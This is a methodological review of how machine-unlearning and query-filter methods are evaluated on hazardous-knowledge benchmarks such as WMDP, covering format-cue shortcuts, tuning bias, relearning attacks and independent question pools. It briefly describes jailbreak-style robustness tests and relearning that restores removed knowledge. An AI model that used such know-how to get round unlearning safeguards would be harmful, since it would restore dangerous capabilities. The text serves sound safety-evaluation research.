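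Testing on held-out questions did not expose the problem. Liu and colleagues trained one classifier on a random tenth of the WMDP questions and tested it on the rest. They trained another only on 300 questions that GPT-4 had written in the style of WMDP. Both classifiers identified every WMDP test question, but the training and test questions all had the topic line. Most of the MMLU training questions had no topic, so Liu and colleagues had added 285 that did, to guard against a related shortcut. A random split can catch a classifier that has memorised particular questions, but not one that relies on a cue present in both the training and test questions.

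The failure of the classifier in the paper's first version showed that WMDP's standard format allows perfect sorting while ignoring the questions. It did not show that a classifier needs this cue, or whether the noise works. In a later version, Liu and colleagues accept the criticism and describe a replacement. They removed the topic line from the training data, had Llama-3.1-405B write 3,000 practice problems from the official WMDP texts, generated retain problems from MMLU's development set, and fine-tuned a different model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, as the classifier.

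After further training on machine-written variations, the new classifier missed 1.0% of WMDP questions that people had rephrased and 3.5% of those with jailbreak-like text added. It missed about 1% of questions cut down to keywords or short phrases, which presumably had no topic line. The false alarm rate stayed at or below 0.1%. The new error rates are better evidence for the repair than the main WMDP accuracy figures, which are the same as in the first version, as expected if both classifiers flag every question.

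### A linear classifier and half the questions

Thaker and colleagues also built their own WMDP classifier, a single linear layer on top of Llama-2-7B that labels a query "forget" or "retain". When they trained it on the WMDP texts, it did no better than chance on the questions. They attribute this to the difference in format between scraped articles and four-choice questions. Format is a more likely explanation than the weak match between texts and questions that Hu and colleagues measured, because a classifier only has to recognise a subject, not know the tested facts, and the biology texts and questions clearly share a subject.

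They then trained the classifier on half of the questions, with WMDP as the forget data and MMLU as the retain data, and tested it on the other half. They also scored it on the full set, because the published results for RMU cover all the questions.

| Test | No unlearning | RMU | Classifier, held-out half | Classifier, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 31.7 | 32.8 |
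| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.8 | 40.5 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 | 45.8 | 34.8 | 38.2 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 49.4 | 50.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 54.1 | 55.7 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.10 | 6.45 | 6.45 |

*Accuracy in per cent, except for MT-Bench, which rates chat answers from 1 to 10.*

Thaker and colleagues call the classifier comparable to RMU in several categories. Among the forget categories, the two are comparable only in biology. RMU was far better on cybersecurity, and the chemistry comparison is unfair because the RMU model had not been trained to unlearn chemistry. If the model answers flagged questions at chance, the classifier caught an estimated 83% of the biology questions but only 22% of the cybersecurity questions, based on the held-out scores.

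On the retain tests, the classifier reduced performance in virology and computer security much less than RMU did. It did worse than RMU on MMLU as a whole and on MT-Bench, probably because it also flagged ordinary requests.

If the classifier had memorised its training questions, it would have caught more of them, and accuracy would be lower on the full set than on the held-out half. The table shows slightly higher accuracy on the full set, so there is no sign of memorisation. The largest gap, in chemistry, is about one standard error, since the held-out half contains only around 200 chemistry questions. The classifier blocked most of WMDP's biology questions but left MMLU's college biology score intact at 69.4%. It may have recognised hazardous content or the way the WMDP authors write questions. A split within WMDP can't separate these explanations, because both halves have the same authors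 and format.

Thaker and colleagues conclude from this experiment that the classifier needs access to the test questions to perform well. The later version of ECO is evidence against extending that conclusion to filters in general. Its classifier also started from the WMDP texts, but a language model first turned them into questions, which removed most of the difference in format from the test questions. The comparison is imperfect because the ECO classifier was a fully fine-tuned model rather than a single linear layer. Still, it is reasonable to try generating practice questions from the forget texts before using the benchmark's questions.

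### Learning from real queries

There is a good case for using filters outside benchmarks. Thaker and colleagues say that filters can be extremely effective in practice, and they object to any rule that would force every method to use the forget data or ignore the form of the queries. They also point out that a company could retrain a classifier on real user queries after deployment. This would be fair because recent queries are a reasonable sample of future ones, and the company can test the filter on queries that arrive after training.

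WMDP questions are not a sample of real user queries, since few people who wanted help with a weapon would send a chatbot a four-choice exam question. Training a filter on half of WMDP and testing it on the other half can provide evidence that it recognises WMDP questions. To support a claim about real users, researchers would have to test it on real queries, or at least on questions written the way users write them.

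Filter methods from 2026 only partly separate the forget data from the test questions. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) groups the forget questions into clusters by meaning and has a language model write a refusal rule for each cluster. If a new query falls close enough to a cluster, a language model checks it against the nearest rules. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the filter refused 93–97% of the WMDP questions and 3% of the MMLU questions. However, the forget data for each subject has as many questions as the full WMDP set, and the paper describes no held-out portion.

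They also set the distance threshold so that at least 95% of each subject's forget questions pass on to the rule check. If the method is scored on those same questions, the high refusal rate is partly due to the threshold. However, the method worked with as few as a dozen or so clusters for biology, and a dozen short rules cannot store 1,273 questions. Writing the rules and setting the threshold with half of the questions, then testing on the other half, would show how well they carry over to new questions.

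Pan and Wang trained a linear classifier on TOFU to compare with their own filter. It refused 100% of the forget questions, which they attribute partly to overfitting. It still refused 92–95% of paraphrases, so it had learned more than exact wording. When they translated the questions into Portuguese, the classifier's refusal rate fell to 12–33%, while their filter's stayed above 92%.

*REDaCT* (2026) filters the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. A small classifier checks each sentence for leaks of forgotten material. Its threshold is set on a held-out validation set, which is good practice, but its training data comes partly from the forget set. If a benchmark scored the same questions, the classifier would have been trained partly on test questions, even though its threshold was set on held-out data.

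### A test for format cues

An experimenter can run the first three steps on a finished filter without retraining it.

1. **Print what the filter receives.** Compare the complete text for a few forget and retain questions, including topic lines, option letters and anything else the test software adds.
2. **Remove the prefixes and retest.** Use at least 400 questions on each side, which fixes each error rate to within about five percentage points. Report missed forget questions and false alarms separately, because a filter that blocks everything misses nothing.
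3. **Test the prefix by itself.** Send the topic line with the question deleted, then put retain topics on forget questions and the reverse. If the filter's decisions follow the topic line, it is not judging the questions.
4. **Equalise the formats.** Give both sides the same template, number of options and range of lengths. Add harmless questions on the same subject by the same writers, or from the same language model, so that style no longer separates the sides.
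5. **Retest in an unfamiliar format.** Short-answer questions will do if the filter trained on multiple choice. If it fails, retrain it on the equalised data and repeat the test with fresh questions, since the ones that exposed the fault are now tuning questions.

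## Tuning without the scoring questions

Methods that change a model's weights also need tuning. The experimenter must choose a learning rate, a number of training steps, usually a weight for the retain set, and sometimes a layer. If the experimenter uses the scoring questions to make these choices, the reported score will be too low on average.

### What the settings control

The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) reports runs of gradient difference on RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, that differ only in this rate. Raising it from 1.18 to 2.70 millionths lowered ROUGE-L recall from 0.053 to 0.033 on the people the model should forget, and from 0.445 to 0.346 on related facts it should keep. Most of the extra damage was therefore to knowledge the model should have kept.

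Extra training steps act much like a higher learning rate, while a larger retain weight keeps the model closer to its old behaviour. Experimenters must also choose which layer's activations RMU and its predecessor CUT will disturb, and they can't tell from the formula which layer will work best. Li and colleagues tried every layer from the third to the last.

Copying good values from another paper rarely works. For CUT, Li and colleagues chose a retain weight of 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B, a larger chat model. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) adjust the weight of the forget loss instead. For NPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they chose 300 on TOFU's 10% split, 1,000 on the 5% split and 0.2 on the 1% split.

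The training loss is also a poor guide. In *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the loss moves steadily in one direction during runs on TOFU, while the test scores improve and then get worse. Researchers therefore have to question the model during tuning, and the benchmark's own questions are the most readily available.

### How much the lowest score flatters

Suppose that 36 equally good configurations would each correctly answer 30% of all the questions one could write about a domain. On a sample of 1,273 questions, the size of WMDP's biology set, each score has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Some configurations will score above 30% and others below it because of which questions are in the sample. An experimenter who picks the configuration with the lowest score therefore picks the one whose score was lowered most by chance.

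For $k$ configurations with true accuracy $p$ and independent errors on $n$ questions, the lowest score falls below the truth by an average of

$$\text{bias} \approx c_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $c_k$ is the average value of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 36 configurations $c_k$ is about 2.12, which gives a bias of 2.7 points. The experimenter would report about 27.3% for a model that would score 30% on new questions.

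| Configurations tried | Bias with 1,273 questions | Bias with 157 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 36 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 9.2 |

*Average bias in percentage points at a true accuracy of 30%, if errors are independent.*

The bias grows slowly with the number of configurations, so cutting a search from 100 configurations to 36 hardly reduces it. The number of questions has a larger effect, but halving the bias takes four times as many questions.

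These figures are upper bounds on the average error due to chance, because the errors are not independent. All 36 configurations answer the same questions, so a sample with many hard ones lowers every score without favoring any configuration. Only the questions on which the configurations disagree can make one of them look better by luck. If the errors of any two configurations have a correlation of $\rho$, the bias shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The 2.7-point bias falls to 1.9 points when $\rho = 0.5$ and to 0.9 points when $\rho = 0.9$. The configurations are also rarely equally good, and luck has less influence on the choice when one is clearly better than the rest.

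A bias of a couple of points can decide which of two similar methods ranks first, or whether a model at 27% counts as being at chance. It can't create the appearance of unlearning where there was none, because the effect of unlearning can be much larger. CUT, for example, lowered Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy by 36 points.

The formula does not account for luck in training. Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds produce different models, so a search tends to pick a lucky run as well as good settings. This is harmless for someone who releases that particular model, since users get the model that scored well. Testing a claim about the method requires more runs with new seeds. Yüce and colleagues report only one final run for each method because of the cost.

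### A bias that more questions do not reduce

Suppose one configuration has lost much of its biology knowledge and scores 30% on WMDP. Another has kept that knowledge but become bad at choosing a letter from A to D on biology questions, and it scores 27%. A search for the lowest WMDP score picks the second model, which forgot less. A million questions in the same format would lead to the same wrong choice with more statistical confidence, because the second model really does score lower, though not because it knows less biology.

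The same can happen with anything the scoring questions have in common, such as their length, their vocabulary or the topic line that misled the ECO classifier. Each additional configuration the experimenter tries is another chance to find a model that fails on the shared feature. A good MMLU score rules out a general failure at multiple choice, but not one that appears only on hazardous biology. The experimenter has to test the chosen model in another format to catch that narrower failure.

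### Searches that used the reported score

For the first release of WMDP, Li and colleagues compared CUT with three older methods and tuned all four. LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on random answers, had 36 configurations, from four learning rates, three step counts and three forget weights. SSD, which weakens the parameters that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, also had 36, from six thresholds and six dampening constants. SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on forget data, had 18 configurations and a few shorter runs.

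The paper mentions no tuning questions for these searches other than WMDP and MMLU. Li and colleagues did split the WMDP questions for another experiment, in which they trained probes on the model's activations for one half and tested them on the other.

The researchers checked scores on the test questions more often than the number of grid cells suggests. They chose the SSD search ranges after trying values by hand, and their final retain weights for CUT, 5,000 and 7, are not among the five values they list for that search. The main comparison still holds, because CUT finished 14 points below its nearest rival, and searching 36 configurations on the first release's 1,520 biology questions makes a method look better by at most about 2.7 points on average.

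SCRUB's results illustrate the risk of tuning by WMDP score alone. One results table gives it 45.2% on biology and 7.09 out of 10 for chat quality, and another gives it 43.4% and 1.43, presumably from a different configuration. Choosing the configuration with the lower biology score would reduce that score by less than two points but leave a model that could hardly hold a conversation.

Li and colleagues' 122 private biology questions could be used to check the tuning if nobody used them in the search. But with so few questions, the standard error is about 4 points, so there could easily be a bias of 2 or 3 points even though scores on the private and public questions are similar.

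Koh and colleagues chose their TOFU settings using the same score they report. Their method, entropy-guided token weighting, concentrates the forget loss on words that the model finds hard to predict. For each method, model size and split, they chose the configuration with the lowest product of the negative logarithm of forget quality and the percentage loss of model utility. Their table comparing the methods reports forget quality, utility loss and this product. They also tuned an additional parameter, a temperature, for their own method, but took the corresponding parameters of most rivals from earlier papers. The extra tuning gave their method more chances to score well, whether through luck or real improvement.

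The product has another weakness, which they acknowledge. One competing method raised the utility of Llama-2-7B by 2.1% on the 10% split, which made its product negative and the best in the column. Its forget quality was about $2 \times 10^{-6}$, far below the usual threshold of 0.05. Requiring a minimum forget quality before comparing products would have excluded it.

*UnlearningSoup* proposes a faster way to tune. Yang and colleagues take the original model and two unlearned versions of it, which may differ only in their random seed, and mix them by averaging their weights. A binary search finds a good mixture of the original and the better unlearned version, and a second search mixes that result with the other version. Testing six to eight mixtures replaces most of the seven training runs in their usual search and saves about 70% of the computing time. This is faster because, on the smallest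 model, a training run takes at least ten minutes, while checking a mixture on a single metric takes about three seconds.

A method that needs fewer training runs can still use the scoring questions to select its models. Yang and colleagues select mixtures on TOFU by a measure that forms part of their reported score, and on WMDP by the reported accuracies. The mixtures lowered average WMDP accuracy by 0.7 to 1.4 points compared with ordinary tuning. Picking the best of six equally good models could by itself produce an apparent improvement of up to about 1 point. But they also picked each ordinary result from six runs, so the two biases should roughly cancel. The gains on MMLU, up to 4.9 points for gradient difference, are too large to be explained by this kind of luck.

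Mixing weights would be a sensible way to tune if the search used questions that were not used for scoring. Using the scoring questions makes it riskier than an ordinary search, because each model takes only three seconds to test, so it is easy to test a thousand.

### Stopping points and feature selection

Each checkpoint at which an experimenter checks the score and may stop the run counts as another configuration. Successive checkpoints have very similar weights and share most of their errors, so choosing among them adds little bias from chance. Fitting to the question format is a greater danger, because a long enough run will usually damage some of the model's abilities. Stopping at the lowest score on the forget questions tends to select a checkpoint where the model has started to produce nonsense.

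LLMU originally stopped once the forget loss reached a set maximum, a rule that needs no questions. Li and colleagues replaced it with a fixed number of steps and tried 500, 750 and 1,000. Either rule is fine if the experimenter sets the maximum or the number of steps beforehand, or picks it with tuning questions.

Some unlearning methods use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. To unlearn biology, an experimenter can switch off the features related to it, but must first identify them. Ranking the features by how much switching each one off lowers WMDP accuracy amounts to searching over thousands of configurations on the scoring questions.

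Switching off a single feature changes few answers, so chance has little effect on any one choice, but these effects add up. If the experimenter switches off 20 features, and three of the wrong answers attributed to each are due to chance, the score falls by up to 60 questions out of 1,273, or 4.7 percentage points. Ranking features by how strongly they respond to forget text compared with retain text avoids the problem because it uses no questions. If the ranking has to use questions, they should be tuning questions.

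### Separate tuning questions

The most direct remedy is a set of questions used only for tuning. In *LLM Unbranding*, Ożóg, Wojciechowska and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from naming a particular company, or revealing it through its slogans and products, when a generic answer would do. They wrote training, validation and evaluation prompts for 20 brands, with no question text shared among the three sets.

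For each brand, Ożóg and colleagues tuned four existing unlearning methods, trying 40 configurations of each (five learning rates by eight training lengths). The validation set contained 40 prompts about the brand, 100 ordinary instructions and 20 questions on general facts. A language model graded the responses. The researchers discarded any configuration whose responses averaged below 4.5 out of 5 for quality, but if every configuration fell below that, they kept the three with the highest quality. They ranked the remaining configurations by a weighted score. Suppressing the brand counted for 50%, measured by averaging the share of responses that named it and the share that gave it away indirectly. Correct answers to the ordinary instructions counted for 30%, and correct answers to the factual questions for 20%.

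With only forty prompts, the standard error is 8 points if a model names the brand in about half of its responses, so the search will sometimes pick the wrong configuration. But the reported score comes from different prompts, so lucky results in the search don't inflate it. A small tuning set therefore lowers performance, while tuning on the scoring questions makes the result look better than it is.

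The published results suggest that the tuning went wrong in places. The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B named the target brand in 50.5% of its responses, compared with 50.8% after tuned NPO and 54.4% after tuned gradient ascent. An experimenter who tuned and reported on the same prompts might never have noticed this problem. The quality threshold is a more likely cause than the small validation set. On the evaluation questions, the unmodified Llama scored 4.64 for quality and the unmodified Mistral-7B only 4.54, so a threshold of 4.5 allows little except mild settings.

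Tuning questions can also differ in text from the scoring questions but test the same facts. The validation prompts follow the formats of the evaluation prompts and ask about the same brands, so a configuration that exploits the format would pass both. The overlap in facts is acceptable when a claim is only about those brands. If the claim is about a domain, the tuning questions should also cover different facts from the scoring questions, which makes them harder to obtain. The next section covers how many to set aside.

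The other drawback is computing time. Testing all 40 configurations for every combination of 20 brands, four methods and four models would require 12,800 unlearned models. Saving a checkpoint after every pass through the data would let one long run supply all eight training lengths, provided that the learning rate schedule does not depend on the planned length.

### A cheap substitute for the reported score

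Yüce and colleagues also avoided tuning on their reported score, but they did so because of the cost. Their final test has a language model grade answers to several paraphrases of each question, and one full evaluation costs about $180. They ran 50 trials per method on TOFU, so tuning on that score would have cost about $9,000 per method.

Yüce and colleagues tuned on *extraction strength* instead of the scoring questions. This is the fraction of the stored answer that the model can complete word for word after being given the beginning. The answer about Carmen Montenegro's genre has ten words, so if the model needs the first four to supply the other six, its extraction strength is 0.6 (the real measure counts tokens). They chose the configuration with the largest gap between extraction strength on retained pairs and on forget pairs.

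The measure is easy to compute because it needs no grader, but a model that recites the whole answer and gets only the last token wrong scores zero, as if it had forgotten everything. This can make the measure misleading. On the small Llama model, FUNDIAL, which directs the forgetting at nouns, and Yüce and colleagues' own method looked about equally good on this tuning measure, with gaps of 0.712 and 0.717. On the final test, where 100 is ideal, FUNDIAL scored 35.4 and their method 78.1.

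A substitute therefore keeps the paraphrases and the grader out of the tuning, but it may select poor settings, and may do so more for some methods than others. FUNDIAL might have done better with settings chosen on paraphrases. An affordable precaution is to run the full evaluation on about five trials, ranging from mild to severe, and check whether both measures rank them in the same order. At these prices, that would cost $900 per method. Yüce and colleagues overrode the substitute once and disclosed it, as anyone who makes such an exception should. On RWKU, the top trial for a method called SatImp had forgotten too little, so they used the runner-up.

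The substitute also used the same forget questions as the final test, in their original wording, so luck on particular facts can carry over from the substitute to the final test. This matters little for a claim about those facts, as on TOFU, but would be a serious gap for a claim about a domain, as on WMDP.

Their searches also showed how much the amount of tuning affects a comparison. RMU, which earlier papers had ranked low on TOFU, scored 85.9 on the larger Llama model after proper tuning. Only their own method (91.7) and JensUn (88.3) scored higher, and JensUn badly damaged the model's responses to ordinary instructions. A new method may therefore beat lightly tuned ones because it was tuned more. Giving each method the same number of trials makes the comparison fairer and roughly equalises the bias from picking the best trial.

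### Settings from outside the target domain

An experimenter can avoid tuning on the target domain by choosing the settings on another. Li and colleagues' textbook forget sets for physics, law and economics would suit this. One could tune RMU on Zephyr-7B with the physics texts and MMLU's physics questions, freeze every setting, then run it on biology with the same model and score the result once on WMDP.

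The drawback is that settings often transfer badly. Yang and colleagues needed about six further rounds of tuning when they moved to a new dataset or model. Yüce and colleagues had to lower the learning rate for gradient difference and its relatives about tenfold when they moved from TOFU to RWKU. When they moved RMU from the small Llama model to the larger one, the best learning rate rose by a factor of 4.5. Poor transfer makes a method look worse than it is, which is safer for anyone relying on the result than making it look better.

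Yüce and colleagues tuned everything on the small model, then kept all the settings except the learning rate and tried five values of it on the larger model. Other experimenters could adapt this compromise by fixing the other settings on physics, for example, and they would then need only a modest set of biology questions to choose among five learning rates. If they have no biology questions to spare and must choose using the scoring questions, the average bias on 1,273 questions is at most about 1.5 points, compared with 2.7 for a grid of 36.

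Koh and colleagues compared methods on WMDP using an approach that needs no forget questions for tuning. They adjusted each method until MMLU accuracy fell from 45% to about 35%, then compared the WMDP scores. Each method therefore lost about the same amount of general knowledge, and the WMDP questions played no part in setting that amount. MMLU scores still varied between 34.3% and 36.2%, and many developers would reject a model that had lost ten points. The approach also gives no way to choose between several configurations that reach the target, and the paper does not explain how Koh and colleagues picked their own method's temperature on WMDP. Their own method's biology score of 36.5% tied with one rival's and was less than a point below NPO's, with a standard error of about 1.3 points on each.

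If the scoring questions have already influenced the settings, the experimenter can still get a fair score by testing the chosen model once on new questions. If there are no new questions, the experimenter should report how many configurations they compared, including abandoned pilot runs and checkpoints, so that readers can work out the largest bias likely to arise from chance. The same applies to choosing fine-tuning settings for a relearning test, except that picking the strongest attack pushes the score up.

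## Splitting questions into independent pools

Experimenters who need separate tuning and scoring questions often have only one list to draw from. Splitting the list at random keeps the same question from appearing in both sets, unless the list contains duplicates, but a question in one set can still help answer a question in the other.

Some pairs of questions test the same fact. WMDP asks twice about the main purpose of the "iocupdate" executable in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, and twice what "grunts" are in Covenant, a tool for controlling compromised computers. Other pairs draw on the same research paper, so a forget text that covers one question may also cover the other. Still other pairs require the same skill. For example, two WMDP questions ask which arguments make a function return a particular number, and a model that can trace code can answer both, even though the functions are different.

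Shuffling often splits such pairs between the two pools. The match for a scoring question lands in the other pool about half of the time if the scoring pool holds half of the questions, and about 80% of the time if it holds only a fifth, so a small scoring pool is especially exposed to overlap.

A random split does less harm when the overlap works against the experimenter's conclusion. Li and colleagues trained probes on the RMU model with half of the WMDP questions, and the probes did only slightly better than chance on the other half. Facts shared between the halves would have raised the probes' accuracy, so the overlap can't explain the low result.

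### What to keep together

The remedy is to group related questions, then assign each group to a single pool. How broad the groups should be depends on the claim the experiment is testing.

| Questions kept together | What the pools may still share | Claim that a low score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Same item | Facts | The model lost the chosen facts, not only one wording of them |
| Same fact | Documents, people, skills | Forgetting spread to other facts in the same material |
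| Same source document | Subject, skills, question style | Forgetting reached documents outside the forget set |
| Same person | Kinds of fact, question templates | The method works on new deletion requests |
| Same subject | Question format | The method works on new subjects |

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) splits its questions by item. For each topic, such as the Challenger disaster, it uses 25 facts and asks about each one in three ways. The direct and reverse questions serve for both unlearning and testing. The indirect ones, which replace the topic's name with a clue like "the disaster of January 1986", serve only for testing. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of its questions gets the model to reveal it. This is a demanding test of those 25 facts, but it doesn't measure whether the model has forgotten the rest of the topic.

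An experimenter could split TOFU by fact, unlearning ten of the twenty question-answer pairs about Carmen Montenegro and testing on the other ten. The pairs on her genre and her book titles would have to go in the same half, because the titles hint at the genre. Splitting WMDP's biology questions by source document would require a record of which paper each question came from. This split would match the situation of a developer who can't find every hazardous text and hopes that unlearning some of them will also remove the knowledge in the others.

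Benchmarks about people often split questions by person, but usually only to separate the people to forget from the people to retain. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, puts all queries about a person in one group or the other, and TOFU does the same. Separating tuning from scoring requires a second split, among the people to forget. For example, TOFU's 10% split, which *Leak@k* (2025) uses, has twenty authors to forget. The experimenter could tune the method on deletion requests for ten of them, freeze the settings, and then run and score it on the other ten.

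The broadest groups in the table are whole subjects. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) sorted MMLU's 58 subsets into ten categories that share little information, then used five as material to forget and five as the retain set. A split by subject is too strict for testing a claim about a single domain, since unlearning biology is not supposed to affect law.

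### How WMDP-Deduped differs from WMDP

Deeb and Roger needed independent pools to test whether retraining an unlearned model on some facts would bring back others. They call facts independent if nobody could realistically guess one of them from the others and the rest of the training data. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980.

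WMDP does not meet this standard, so Deeb and Roger made a filtered version called WMDP-Deduped. They left out chemistry and used keywords such as "What is the output" to remove questions that test a skill. To find duplicates, they used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared questions with questions and answers with answers, and set the similarity limit at 0.7 for cybersecurity and 0.6 for biology. They read the pairs just below these limits and found none that seemed to be about the same facts.

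The researchers filtered the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785 and divided these at random into five pools of 157. They describe the filter as very aggressive and say that most of the questions it excluded were false positives.

WMDP-Deduped therefore mostly tests recall, while much of the original cybersecurity set tests whether a model can read code or network traffic. A low score on WMDP-Deduped is weak evidence that a model has lost those abilities, and it is not directly comparable with a published WMDP score. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it is hard to build independent pools for a capability such as coding. Roger (2024) is more optimistic about unlearning skills in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the paper, because most skills depend on facts. To write Python, for example, a model has to know its syntax.

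Deeb and Roger unlearn on all five pools, then retrain on four and score the fifth. Their split keeps the scoring questions separate from the retraining data, but the forget data still covers those questions. An experimenter who uses the pools to support a claim about a domain should unlearn on at most four, so that at least one is left for scoring.

### Checking that pools are independent

A similarity filter can miss dissimilar questions where the answer to one helps answer the other, such as those about Montenegro's genre and titles. A more direct test is to train a model on one pool and check whether it improves on the other.

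1. **Find a model that knows neither pool.** For invented facts, use the base model before anyone has taught it the facts. WMDP is harder, because ordinary models already know many of the answers, and fine-tuning may simply help them use that knowledge. A model trained on data without the hazardous texts, like those in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), is a better candidate.
2. **Score it on pool B.** This gives the starting point, which may differ from 25%.
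3. **Fine-tune it on pool A.** Use the format of the scoring questions, and train until the model answers pool A well. A model that has not learned pool A can't reveal what pool A teaches.
4. **Score it on pool B again.** A rise means that pool A taught the model something useful for pool B, which may be a fact, a skill or a way of exploiting the format.
5. **Repeat with the question text deleted from both pools.** If the model still improves when it sees only the answer options, the improvement probably comes from clues in the options.
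6. **Swap the pools.** Leakage can be stronger in one direction, since a specific fact often reveals a general one but not the reverse.
7. **Regroup if necessary.** Look at the questions that the model newly answers correctly, move related groups to the same side, and run the check again.

Deeb and Roger checked whether questions were independent in one of their datasets, Random Birthdays, which pairs randomly generated names with random years of birth. They took a model that had never seen the birthdays, trained it on some and tested it on others. The highest accuracy they obtained on the four-option questions was 31.2%.

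A score of 31.2% on one pool of 157 questions means 49 correct answers, compared with about 39 from guessing. The standard error of a guesser's score is 3.5 percentage points, so 31.2% is 1.8 standard errors above chance. A single run would do this well by luck about 4% of the time. But this was the best of several results, and Deeb and Roger's usual search covers six learning rates, with a score after each of six passes through the data. The best of 36 independent guessers would average about 32% on 157 questions. If the 31.2% is an average over two pools, as in their other experiments, the best of 36 would average about 30%. Scores from successive passes are not independent, so the best score expected from guessing is somewhat lower, and slight leakage remains possible.

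It also helps to convert the score into a share of answers known. If a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $a = k + 0.25(1-k)$, which gives

$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

For 31.2%, $k$ is about 8%, so even if none of the excess were luck, the training birthdays would have revealed only about one answer in twelve.

### When chance is not 25%

WMDP's answer options contain many clues to the correct answer, unlike the options in a birthday question, which are just years. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions and options like "All of the above" are usually correct. A model that learned nothing from pool A except to pick the longest option would score about 42% on pool B. Someone who compared that score with the 25% expected from random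 guessing would mistake it for evidence that the pools share facts.

The same study tested the small model Gemma-2b-it with the options in all 24 orders. The model answered 172 questions correctly in every order. It still chose the correct answer every time for 39 of those when the prompt left out the question.

*Deep Ignorance* describes a larger version of this test, in which three models all chose the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 biology questions when shown only the answer choices. Three models guessing independently would all be right on about 20. A model that got these 405 right and guessed on the other 868 would score 49%. Some of the 405 may reflect real knowledge, since a model that knows biology can sometimes spot the only true statement among four. *Deep Ignorance* treats all 405 as open to shortcuts and uses the remaining 868 as a more robust test.

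Every pool contains these clues, so splitting the questions differently does not remove them. The experimenter can drop the affected questions, rewrite the options to be similar in length, or report accuracy separately for questions whose longest option is wrong.

### What the check can miss

An early version of Random Birthdays listed a few names twice, with different birth years. The independence check would probably have missed this because it tests for a rise in accuracy, and teaching a model the wrong year for a name is more likely to lower accuracy. A conference reviewer asked about duplicates, and Deeb and Roger corrected the data. With the corrected data, retraining no longer recovered most of the birthdays after two of the three unlearning methods, which reversed one of their findings. They do not explain how a few duplicates had such a large effect.

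Unlearning one fact can also affect another, even when neither can be inferred from the other. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, made a small Llama model unlearn "The capital of France is Paris". By their measure, which compares weight updates, this affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly, because the model uses some of the same internal representations for both facts. A lower score on an independent pool may therefore come from damage to something general, such as how the model handles the word "capital".

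### WMDP's 122 withheld questions

The 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues withheld were an early private pool. In the final version of their paper, they repeated the comparison with RMU in place of CUT. Both before and after unlearning, Zephyr-7B again had similar accuracy on the private and public questions. Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

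The comparison before unlearning shows that the two sets were about equally difficult for the model, so the drops in accuracy can be compared. If RMU or the search over its settings had fitted the public questions specifically, accuracy on the private questions should have fallen less. It fell about as much, which is good evidence against a large effect of that kind. Keeping the questions private also keeps them out of a model's training data by preventing copies on the web.

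However, the comparison can't reveal a problem that affects both sets equally, such as shared source papers or a model that has become bad at choosing answer letters on hazardous biology questions.

With only 122 private questions, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between the two sets is about ±8.5 percentage points at 30% accuracy. Li and colleagues also chose the most sensitive questions for the private set rather than a random sample. This makes the set useful for testing whether unlearning extends to worse hazards, but less suitable for testing leakage alone.

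### The price in precision

Every question set aside for tuning makes the reported score less precise. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions, the 95% interval extends about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

on either side. Halving WMDP's 1,273 biology questions widens it from 2.5 to 3.6 points at 30% accuracy.

Repeated filtering and splitting can leave few questions for scoring. Sondej and Yang started with WMDP-Deduped and kept only questions with answers under 60 characters, excluding "all of the above" and "none of the above". They then dropped the questions on which their model did worse than chance, leaving 144 on biology. They used about 20% of these to develop their method and kept 112 for the final comparison. For the relearning test, they retrained on 80% of those 112 and scored on the other 20%, or about 22 questions.

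| Scoring questions | Number | 95% interval at 30% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All WMDP biology questions | 1,273 | ±2.5 points |
| Half of them | 637 | ±3.6 |
| Two WMDP-Deduped pools | 314 | ±5.1 |
| One WMDP-Deduped pool | 157 | ±7.2 |
| Li and colleagues' withheld questions | 122 | ±8.1 |
| Sondej and Yang's final biology pool | about 22 | ±19 |

With 22 questions, an experimenter can detect a method that removes nearly everything, but can't rank two methods that differ by ten points.

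Removing true duplicates reduces precision less than the drop in the number of questions suggests. If questions come in groups of $m$ on the same fact, and results within a group have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ questions give the same precision as $n/(1+(m-1)r)$ independent ones. With $m = 3$ and $r = 0.5$, the 75 questions on each topic in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* give the same precision as about 38 independent ones. But most of the questions that Deeb and Roger's filter removed were not duplicates, so WMDP-Deduped lost a good deal of precision.

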